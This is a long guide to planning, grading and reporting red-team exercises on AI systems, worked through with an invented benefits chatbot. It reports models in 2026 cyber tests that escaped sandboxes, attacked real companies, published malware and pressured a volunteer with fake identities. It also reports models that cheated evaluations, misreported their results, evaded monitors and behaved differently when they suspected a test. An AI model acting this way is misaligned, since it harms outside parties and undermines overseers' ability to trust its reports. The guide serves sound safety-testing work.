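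The official guides from Japan AISI, NIST and the UK government are all older than the 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into outside companies' systems, so a team needs newer advice on containing its tests. The latest edition on Japan AISI's website in August 2026 was from March 2025. NIST's profile of generative AI risks dates from July 2024, and in spring 2026 the reference page *NIST AI 600-1* reported that NIST had announced no update and no extension to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. The UK government's advice is from October 2023.

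### Choosing the harms and the version

The team cannot test every sentence a claimant might type, so it has to decide which harms to look for. NIST's profile lists 12 risks, including confabulation (confident false statements), loss of privacy, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Confabulation and privacy matter most for the benefits chatbot, and weapons hardly matter. Japan AISI recommends turning each chosen harm into a "risk scenario", which describes what goes wrong, where in the system, and with what damage. The team then writes an "attack scenario", which describes where an attacker gets in and which methods he combines.

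A brief can be narrow or open. UK AISI, which helped with GOV.UK Chat, describes both kinds in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In scenario-based probing, an expert tests whether a model will help with defined steps, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the expert gives the model an aim such as "make a lot of money" and explores how far it gets. The department's narrow brief might be to make the chatbot tell an eligible carer that she can't claim. Its open brief might be to make a claimant lose money in any way. Results from the narrow brief are easier to count and repeat, while the open one can reveal harms that the assessors never listed. A team with two weeks could reasonably give the open brief one day.

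The team also has to choose between testing the model alone and testing the whole chatbot. Claimants will use the whole chatbot, and Japan AISI warns that a well-tested model from an outside supplier doesn't guarantee the security of the system around it. But if a guardrail blocks an attack, the team doesn't learn what the model would have answered, which matters if someone later loosens the guardrail. The department controls its own guardrails, so its team can attack the whole chatbot first and then repeat the blocked attempts with the guardrails off.

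Testing the live service gives the most realistic results, but it can slow the service for real users, and hostile inputs can damage a system that learns from its conversations. Most teams will prefer to test a staging copy, which closely resembles the live system, and accept that some results may differ.

Japan AISI recommends holding the first exercise before release, with the red team analysing risks from the planning stage. The department can then fix flaws before they hurt anyone. After release, the team can learn from real conversations, in which claimants make mistakes that testers may not have thought of. UK AISI suggests testing again when the system has a major update, when it gains new tools, and when outsiders discover new ways around safeguards. A department that spends its whole testing budget before launch will have no money to test the new model when its supplier replaces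 the old one.

### Who should attack

In-house teams know the system and can start immediately. However, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) discusses the criticism that they often lack diversity, know too much about the system to test it blind, and look for the harms that developers have named rather than those that users would name.

Outside red teams cost more than internal ones and need vetting. Japan AISI recommends a contract that covers confidential information and security, forbids subcontracting, and allows audits where necessary. The contract can also specify who is liable if the exercise causes damage. Even an internal team should be independent of the product manager, but the manager still has to take part because he provides the test environment and will have to fix the problems the team finds.

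Whether to recruit experts or members of the public as red teamers depends on the harm being tested for. A benefits adviser will recognise a subtly wrong answer that a security specialist would accept, and people who have claimed benefits know how claimants describe their lives. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of language, culture, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. But a department shouldn't invite the public to try to get instructions for a weapon from a system. Red teamers can also suffer psychological harm from the material they see, so they need breaks and the right to withdraw.

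Besides human attackers, Japan AISI describes programs that run through a stored collection of attacks and AI agents that write their own attacks when given an aim. The programs are fast and make attempts easy to reproduce, but they can't invent attacks for a particular system, and they report many false successes. An AI agent may find something that experts would miss, but directing it takes skill. People adapt best to what the system does, but the quality of their work depends most on who does it. Japan AISI therefore suggests scanning with a program first and having experts verify and develop the results. For the benefits chatbot, the stored attacks will mostly be irrelevant, because few people have collected attacks that would mislead a carer about her earnings.

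### Exercises open to the public

Some organisers have recruited on a much larger scale. At DEF CON in 2023, thousands of people attacked eight language models in what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever.

NIST's pilot was smaller, but its grading is better documented. In September and October 2024, the agency and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, held an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three applications: a television guide that was supposed to avoid spoilers, a meal planner that had to respect dietary restrictions, and a travel planner that had to stick to facts. The harmless subjects stood in for serious ones. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

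Human annotators then judged whether an application had broken its rules. NIST (2025) counted an application as failing if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so a television guide that refused every question would have failed. NIST also put fixed questions to the applications and had other people use the applications in realistic ways. It combined the annotators' judgements with the testers' own ratings.

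| Application | Risk score from fixed questions | From red teamers | From realistic use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores run to 10, and a higher score means more risk. NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but each row shows how the methods differed. Red teamers produced the highest score for only one of the three applications. The television guide did worst with people who weren't trying to break it, and the meal planner did worst on the fixed questions. The meal planner had only eight fixed questions, so a few bad answers could have dominated its score. Still, the pilot supports running a benchmark and a trial with ordinary users as well as a red team.

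Humane Intelligence chose participants from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person at the CAMLIS security conference on 24–26 October 2024. Two teams attacked office software and models that four owners had submitted, trying to produce failures in six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether NIST's generative AI profile was a useful guide to the work.

In late 2024, the nonprofit and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge on cultural bias, in person and online, in nine countries and nine languages. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the challenge produced data for new benchmarks and identified areas that the Singapore government is now pursuing. Testing only in English would miss stereotypes that a model repeats only in other languages.

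Kennedy and colleagues propose making such exercises routine. A public body would organise them, developers would submit their products, and residents would attack them. Small companies would get testing they couldn't afford, and people who know the local norms would help decide what counts as harm. The proposal is attractive, but there is little evidence for it. Several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence, which ran all three of the exercises they describe, and the paper gives no failure rates. Volunteers also may not resemble the people a system affects. Carers with little free time probably wouldn't enter a hacking competition, so the benefits department would have to recruit and pay them.

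### Access and time

The UK government advises developers to give outside evaluators more time as the expected risks grow or the models become harder to evaluate. According to UK AISI, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A standard round with some expert red teaming takes one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming can take several. Under this system, a worrying result in a less intensive round triggers a more intensive one.

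For frontier models, the UK government also recommends three kinds of deeper access:

- Evaluators should be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, because anyone who obtained a copy could do the same.
- They should get a version without safeguards, which shows what users could do if they found a way past them.
- They should be able to study every component of the finished system, since a red team can't find all the flaws in defences that it can't test.

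Developers reasonably worry that a model is easier to steal if evaluators download it to their own machines, and that details of the defences would help an attacker. The UK government accepts that evaluators may have to work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's computers, provided the evaluators can still fine-tune it.

The benefits department can't offer most of this because it only rents its model, so its team will have to do "black-box" testing of the model, without knowledge of its inner workings. The department can choose between black-box and "white-box" testing for the rest of the chatbot. Black-box testers are in much the same position as a real attacker. White-box testers, who can read the chatbot's instructions and the guardrails' settings, will find more in the same time, which partly makes up for real attackers having no deadline. Because its testers have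 only two weeks, the department should probably show them everything it has.

### Tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases among 141,006 test runs. By September the company had found a fourth, in runs that its first search had missed.

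All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Each model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each was told it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
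| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Insisted that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
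| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it revised that view in its September 2026 assessment. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying simulated results to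 the real world, but a test plan can't rely on the model to notice a mistake and stop.

Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. That supports putting containment first, though OpenAI's case shows that a model may break out of a sealed environment.

According to its *Incident Report* (2026), UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert, three days after the behaviour began.

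UK AISI and Anthropic have both changed their rules since. From their lessons, and from the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a test plan for an AI agent should now specify the following:

- **Network.** The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model itself. Anyone who wants to open the internet has to justify it.
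- **Checks beforehand.** Staff confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. Earlier, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, they have the model try to escape.
- **A solvable task.** An agent that can't finish its task by the intended route looks for others. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.
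- **Scope.** Every prompt lists the targets, permitted actions and network limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the agent leaves the scope. Reasoning alone isn't enough. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated.

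Some older advice now needs qualifying. Japan AISI suggests that teams arrange to exclude their tests from security monitoring or suppress alerts where necessary, because an exercise can trigger so many. But UK AISI discovered its incident through such an alert, so labelling test traffic is safer than suppressing alerts. The UK government's recommendation to test versions without safeguards is still sound because it measures what a model can do, but those versions need the strongest containment.

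A chatbot that only answers questions can't attack a company by itself. But if the department uses an AI agent to attack its chatbot, all of these rules apply to the agent.

### Running the attempts and grading them

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Japan AISI recommends deciding in advance what counts as success and how often to repeat each attempt. Repeating attempts by hand takes a lot of experts' time, and UK AISI says its experts usually test each scenario only once. If an attack works one time in five, testers have an 80% chance of missing it with one try, but only about an 11% chance with ten. The department can have people devise the attempts and a simple program repeat them.

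The grading rule should be in writing before anyone sees a result. Suppose the chatbot tells an eligible carer, "You probably earn too much, but check this page." This answer passes under a rule that accepts any answer with a correct link, but fails under one based on what a claimant would believe after reading it. The department could report two very different failure rates from the same conversations, and the product manager would have a reason to prefer the lower one.

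A suitable rule for the department has three outcomes:

- **Wrong advice:** the answer would leave a reasonable claimant with a false belief about whether she qualifies, how much she would get or when she must apply, whatever links it contains.
- **Needless refusal:** the chatbot declines a question that the published guidance answers.
- **Pass:** anything else, including a correct answer in clumsy words.

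People disagree about whether a conversation breaks a rule even when the rule is written down. In NIST's pilot, annotators judged 508 conversations from all three kinds of testing, and more than one person judged some of them. Before a calibration step meant to align their standards, the annotators gave 185 verdicts of a violation, 445 of no violation and 111 of "unable to determine". A smaller, calibrated set contains 49 verdicts of a violation and 218 of none. Excluding the undecided verdicts, violations made up 29% of the original set and 18% of the calibrated one. Some of this difference may come from which conversations are in the smaller set, but a department that had graded its chatbot only once, without calibration, might well have published the wrong figure.

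Two graders should practise on the same 20 conversations, discuss their differences and clarify the rule before they start. They should then grade separately, with a third person to settle disagreements. Language models can do some of the grading. UK AISI gives these models marking schemes written by experts and calibrates the models against human scores.

Testers should save every input and answer, because somebody will have to repeat the successful attacks after the system is fixed. NIST's questionnaire for red teamers is also worth copying. In it, red teamers report how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort that took, and whether it was obvious when one had succeeded. They also report harmful results outside the scenario, which a strict grading rule would miss.

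### Repair, retest and report

If the team finds an urgent flaw, such as a way to read other people's conversations, it should tell the department the same day rather than wait for the report. For everything else, Japan AISI recommends setting priorities by urgency and risk, and making repairs in stages. The department might block questions about carers' earnings the same day, rewrite the chatbot's instructions that week, and later add a component that checks every figure against the guidance.

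Majumdar and colleagues regard an exercise without this follow-up as performative, and they want teams to check that a fix hasn't caused new problems. The retest should therefore include ordinary questions as well as the successful attacks, to catch new needless refusals.

In the Japanese procedure, the red team writes a report on what it did and found, and the product manager then writes the final report, adding the effect on the business and possible remedies. The manager knows the business effects and remedies best but also wants to launch the product, so senior management should receive both reports. The procedure also dissolves the red team after management approves the improvement plan but before anyone has carried it out. Japan AISI recommends a new round of red teaming afterwards if necessary, but it is simpler to arrange at the start for the same testers to do the retest.

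Deciding how much to publish is harder. The UK government advises letting evaluators share and discuss their results, except where this would spread dangerous or proprietary information or harm competition. Japan AISI stresses that an attacker could exploit a leaked report. The department can satisfy both by publishing the harms it tested for, the version tested, the hours spent, the number of attempts and failures, and the repairs made, while withholding the exact wording of successful attacks.

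### A plan for the benefits chatbot

This invented plan covers one exercise before launch.

| Item | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Harms in scope | Wrongly telling someone not to claim, wrongly telling someone that he qualifies, revealing another user's conversation, and one day with an open brief |
| Version | The version due for launch, guardrails on, in a staging copy that holds only invented conversations |
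| Access | Testers see the chatbot's instructions, guardrail settings and web pages, and the model's supplier has agreed to the test |
| Containment | The staging copy can connect only to the supplier's model, staff check this every morning, and no AI agents act as attackers |
| Attempts | The team devises 60, and a program runs each one ten times, giving 600 conversations |
| Grading | Two graders apply the written rule separately, at about three minutes a conversation |
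| Retest | 100 repeats of successful attempts and 100 ordinary questions |
| Timetable | Week 1 preparation, weeks 2–3 attacks, week 4 repeats and grading, weeks 5–6 repairs, week 7 retest and report |

| Role | People | Hours each | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise lead, from outside the product team | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Benefits advisers from a charity | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Security testers from an outside firm | 2 | 40 | 80 |
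| Paid claimants, including carers and people who write English as a second language | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Graders who know the benefit rules and take no part in the attacks | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Engineer from the product team | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Senior official who accepts the remaining risk | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **15** | | **372** |

Grading takes over a fifth of the hours, and a department that sets aside time only for the attacks will probably rush the grading. The exercise lead settles the graders' disagreements. The plan leaves out AI attackers because containing and supervising them would take more effort than they are likely to save on a chatbot this simple.

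The stopping rules are:

- The lead stops the whole exercise if real personal data appears, if test traffic reaches the live service or any other unapproved address, or if the monitoring fails. It restarts only after she has recorded the cause and the repair.
- Any tester may stop a session without giving a reason.
- If a serious flaw also affects a service already in use, the lead tells the senior official the same day.
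- Nobody ends the attacks early because the results look good, or because the first flaw seems bad enough.
- If wrong advice not to claim still appears in the retest, the launch waits until the team has repaired it or the senior official has accepted the risk in writing.

The plan takes seven weeks, but a minister may already have announced a launch in five. In that case, the department should cut the number of red-team attempts and keep the retest. Without the retest, a failed repair would reach claimants after the department had reported the problem as fixed.

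## Judging what a red-team result shows

If the benefits department's red team makes 300 attempts to get wrong advice from the chatbot, and the chatbot answers correctly every time, its true failure rate could plausibly still be 1%. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent attempts without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. At a 1% failure rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The team would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%.

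The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who keeps trying. If a system fails 1% of the time, 300 attempts give him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

If the team does find failures, its estimate of the failure rate is still rough. Three failures in 60 attempts is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 14%. If all 60 attempts used the false claim that an adviser had already approved the user, and the department expects that claim in 1,000 conversations a month, the interval runs from about 20 to about 140 wrong confirmations a month. If the department had decided to tolerate 60, it couldn't tell whether it was over its limit.

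### What to count

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. In the exercise planned for the chatbot, the team devises 60 attempts and a program runs each ten times. If all 600 conversations were clean, dividing 3 by 600 would give an upper bound of 0.5%. But ten runs of the same wording tend to turn out alike. If they always did, the team would have only 60 independent results, and the bound would be about 5%. The right figure is somewhere in between. New wordings lower the bound faster than extra repeats do, though the team still needs repeats to catch an attack that works one time in five.

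Pooling results from different models can also mislead. UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs it examined after its July 2026 incident, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for Claude Mythos 5 alone as nine runs out of 43, or 21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%. That apparently leaves one run in 79 for all the other models, so the pooled 8% makes Mythos 5 look better than it should and the rest look worse.

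Refusals cause a similar problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) tests whether models can escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watches their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 16% is the better guide to how often the model escaped in this test, while the 45% better reflects what it can do once it tries. Neither figure applies directly to the public version, because UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

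### Attacks are not a sample of ordinary use

Even a correct count of failures doesn't give the failure rate that claimants will experience, because testers deliberately look for the wordings most likely to make the system fail. To estimate that rate, testers would have to send the same kinds of question in the same proportions as in real use.

Red-team results can overstate or understate the risk in real use. Say the testers find a wording that makes the chatbot fail 30% of the time, but only one claimant in 1,000 would use it. That wording adds 0.03 percentage points to the failure rate in real use. Another 5% of claimants ask what happens if they change jobs in the middle of a month, which no tester thought of, and the chatbot gets 4% of those questions wrong. That adds 0.2 points, nearly seven times as much, but the red team's report would include only the 30% figure.

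The wording of a question can by itself have a large effect on a model's answer. UK AISI tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI when asked. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. The institute concluded that tests built on narrow, artificial sets of questions give a misleading picture of real behaviour.

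A flaw is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result. One wrong answer proves that the chatbot can give it, and the department can start fixing the problem without knowing how common it is. A clean result shows only that these testers didn't find a failure in the time they had. UK AISI wrote in its early lessons that the science was too new for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. The team can still use the failure rate among attacks to compare two versions of the chatbot, provided it runs the same attacks on both.

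### "Security theater" and the reply

Security theater means precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. In 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* used the term to describe what companies and policymakers do when they present red teaming as an answer to every risk. The paper compared six exercises from 2023 or earlier, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found little consistency in what they tested, how they tested or what they disclosed.

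Some organisations ran a single round of testing, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Most set a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and hoped testers would explore many kinds of harm. Some testers with little time instead kept returning to the area where harmful output was easiest to get. Such an exercise could leave a risk that takes days to explore untested.

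Reporting was just as uneven. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those three led to a full published dataset, which contained 38,961 attacks. The organisations usually disclosed what they had spent on crowdworkers, but not on experts. Outsiders could not easily judge how the organisations followed up on the results. Anthropic, for instance, was still piloting a way to tell affected parties about the flaws its national security testers had found.

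The paper acknowledges that its evidence covers only what organisations chose to disclose, and companies may use red teaming effectively in private. Its criticism is therefore more convincing when applied to public claims about red teaming than to the practice itself.

Defenders of red teaming usually argue that it finds faults no fixed test would. A developer can block every attack on a known list and still be vulnerable to a new one. UK AISI's experience supports this, since its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested by December 2025.

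A fixed test can also produce a good score for the wrong reason. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations, appearing to complete a task when they had exploited a loophole. In November 2026, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* described testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The score was nearly perfect, and the few runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

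The reply is right about discovery but doesn't address the complaint about reporting. A red team can find serious faults, and the company can still publish only one sentence saying it red-teamed the model.

### Reporting since 2024

Some recent reports are fuller. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on how testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, on independent outside testing, and on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers that last topic in less than a page. UK AISI published results on sabotage by several Claude models and noted that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

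A few reports from leading organisations can't show that the whole industry has improved. Developers also have no common format to follow, since the state laws on frontier models don't specify what a red-team report must contain.

A long report can also omit the figure a reader most needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which says that in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the technical report gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how much less to trust the clean results.

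### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens the evidence from a test that finds no bad behavior, because the model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Fortune (2025) reported an early public example from a check for political flattery, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. The testers called that check "somewhat clumsy".

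Better-designed tests haven't solved the problem. In a UK AISI test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网 also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The 96% and Anthropic's 43% measure different things. A model can consider that it is in a test and still do what it would have done otherwise.

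Suppose a model shows no bad behaviour in 300 test runs, but in 96% of them it raises the possibility that it is being tested. If the model behaves no differently when it raises this possibility, all 300 runs count, and the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour is about 1%. The 12 runs in which it didn't raise the possibility give an upper bound of about 22% on their own. A reader can't choose between the two figures without knowing whether the model behaves differently when it raises the possibility of a test.

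More runs don't correct the error that arises when a model behaves better because it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.4% of them. With 30,000 runs, the confidence interval would be narrower, but the estimate would still be about 1.4%, far below the 10% rate in situations the model believes are real.

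Researchers can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by telling the model that it is in a test and comparing the results. peralice added a line to one of the tempting tasks saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). The result is tentative because it comes from one unusual task and a couple of days' work. If it holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating about fivefold.

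Testers sometimes give up on drawing a conclusion. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. This is also a problem for compliance in Europe. The EU Code of Practice requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by underperforming on purpose (Apollo Research, 2026).

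A model's belief that a test isn't real weakens bad results less than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test from UK AISI's July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any failure by saying that the model knew the situation wasn't real.

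Good results are harder to explain than bad ones. Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have noticed that they were being tested.

### Who seems to be asking

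A model may also respond to who seems to be asking. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They gave Claude models the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 people, then set tasks unrelated to the user's identity. The people were well-known AI figures, invented colleagues of theirs, celebrities, and ordinary Americans.

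The average effects were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. It refused borderline requests about as often with both groups. The effect was larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and the share of trials in which it stopped to reason rose by 25 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison for Askell on 24 models from six families, and 22 of them expressed lower confidence with her than with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16.

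Testers can't rely on a model's reasoning to show whether their identity has changed its behaviour. An older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, even though their behaviour still shifted. If a company's safety staff test under their own names, they may therefore see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees. They can check for this easily by running the same attacks under ordinary names and comparing the results. If the benefits chatbot passes account details to its model, its testers shouldn't log in with a security firm's email addresses.

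Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, is not convinced that having people review random interactions is the answer, because it doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

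Chiodo's approach would deal with two problems, since ordinary conversations come from the right distribution and give the model little reason to suspect a test. Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. Department staff who read 100 conversations a week would expect to see one such failure about every two years, after many claimants had received the bad advice. Sampling is the better measure for wrong answers about eligibility, which are fairly common and which the department already knows to look for. The department should rely on attacks before launch to test for leaks of stored conversations.

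When its supplier replaces the model, the department can give the new model real questions from past conversations, with personal details removed, before claimants use it. This tests the model on ordinary use, but it won't reveal a kind of misuse that nobody has tried yet.

### How long the experts needed

A clean result also depends on how hard the testers tried. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers two years of research on more than 30 systems, reports how long expert testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement and adds that protection still varies between companies.

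Suppose the experts needed 10 minutes to break the older model. The newer one, which took forty times as long, would then have needed 6 hours and 40 minutes. A team with four hours would have broken the older model and reported the newer one as clean, although both were vulnerable. With two working days, the same team would probably have broken both. A pass or fail therefore means little without the number of hours spent testing, and a report that says "no jailbreak in 80 expert hours" is much more useful than one that says only "no jailbreak found".

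The increase improves safety, because many people who would spend ten minutes trying to misuse a model won't spend a day on it. But it measures only the time needed to first discover a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes one that works, others can copy it in seconds until the developer blocks it. The figures also depend on the skill of UK AISI's testers, so another team's hours aren't directly comparable.

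### What a usable report states

A reader needs seven pieces of information to judge a red-team result. The entries in the last column are invented examples based on the exercise planned for the benefits chatbot.

| Item | Too vague | Usable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | "Our latest chatbot" | The version due for launch, with its model version, instructions and guardrail settings, in a staging copy |
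| Access | "Full access" | Testers read the instructions, guardrail settings and web pages, but could not see inside the model |
| Hours | "Extensive testing" | 188 hours of attacks by two benefits advisers, two security testers and six paid claimants |
| Grading rule | "Harmful answers" | An answer fails if it would leave a reasonable claimant with a false belief about eligibility, amount or deadline. Two graders agreed on 561 of 600 conversations before settling the rest. |
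| Failures found | "A small number of issues" | 3 of 60 attempts produced wrong advice at least once, in 21 of 600 conversations. All three concerned earnings that change from month to month. |
| Fixes | "We have addressed all issues" | Engineers rewrote the instructions on earnings. The three attempts then produced no failures in 100 repeats. |
| Not tested | Nothing | Questions in Welsh, conversations of more than 20 messages, next April's benefit rates, attacks by AI agents |

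A reader can use these details to work out what the report doesn't state. The 100 repeats without a failure put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for those three wordings, assuming a similar mix of the three, but they are almost no evidence about a wording that nobody tried. Only 48 of the 188 hours were by people who have claimed benefits, so testers may have given less attention to mistakes that ordinary claimants would trigger than to break-ins.

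The question bank in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* adds several useful items, including the level of risk the organisation had decided to accept, who may see the full report, and why any details were withheld. For a frontier model, the report should also state how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested, how its behaviour differed when it did, and whose names and accounts the testers used.

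A charity that helps Welsh-speaking carers would learn from the "not tested" row that nobody has checked the chatbot's answers for its clients, and could ask the department to check them before launch. The product manager will probably be most tempted to cut this row, because it looks like a list of the team's shortcomings.

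## Carrying out an independent audit

A charity that reads the benefits department's red-team report has to trust the department about the 188 hours of attacks and the 100 clean repeats, but an independent auditor can ask for the timesheets and the saved conversations. The auditor first decides what to audit, chooses the criteria and agrees on what she may see. She then gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria, drafts her findings, gets the organisation's response and publishes a report. Later, she returns to check whether anything has changed.

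Few of these steps have a settled form for AI. Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits of frontier developers, which they define as involving deep access to private information, did not yet exist in January 2026. They count a few recent reviews as early examples of the lowest level of such audits.

### What to audit

The benefits chatbot is easy to define for an audit as one version, with its instructions, guardrails and web pages, on a given date. But the department only rents the underlying model, so the auditor has to take some things about it on trust. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model.

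They want auditors to examine the model's developer as a whole company, because an accurate finding about one released model can still mislead. They describe four ways in which this happens:

- The auditor tests the flagship model, while a riskier one, such as an internal research model, goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the instructions after the audit, and the finding no longer describes what people use.
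- Each component is safe alone but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm once other software lets it use tools over many steps.
- The public service is well protected, but the servers that store the model's weights (its trained parameters) are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

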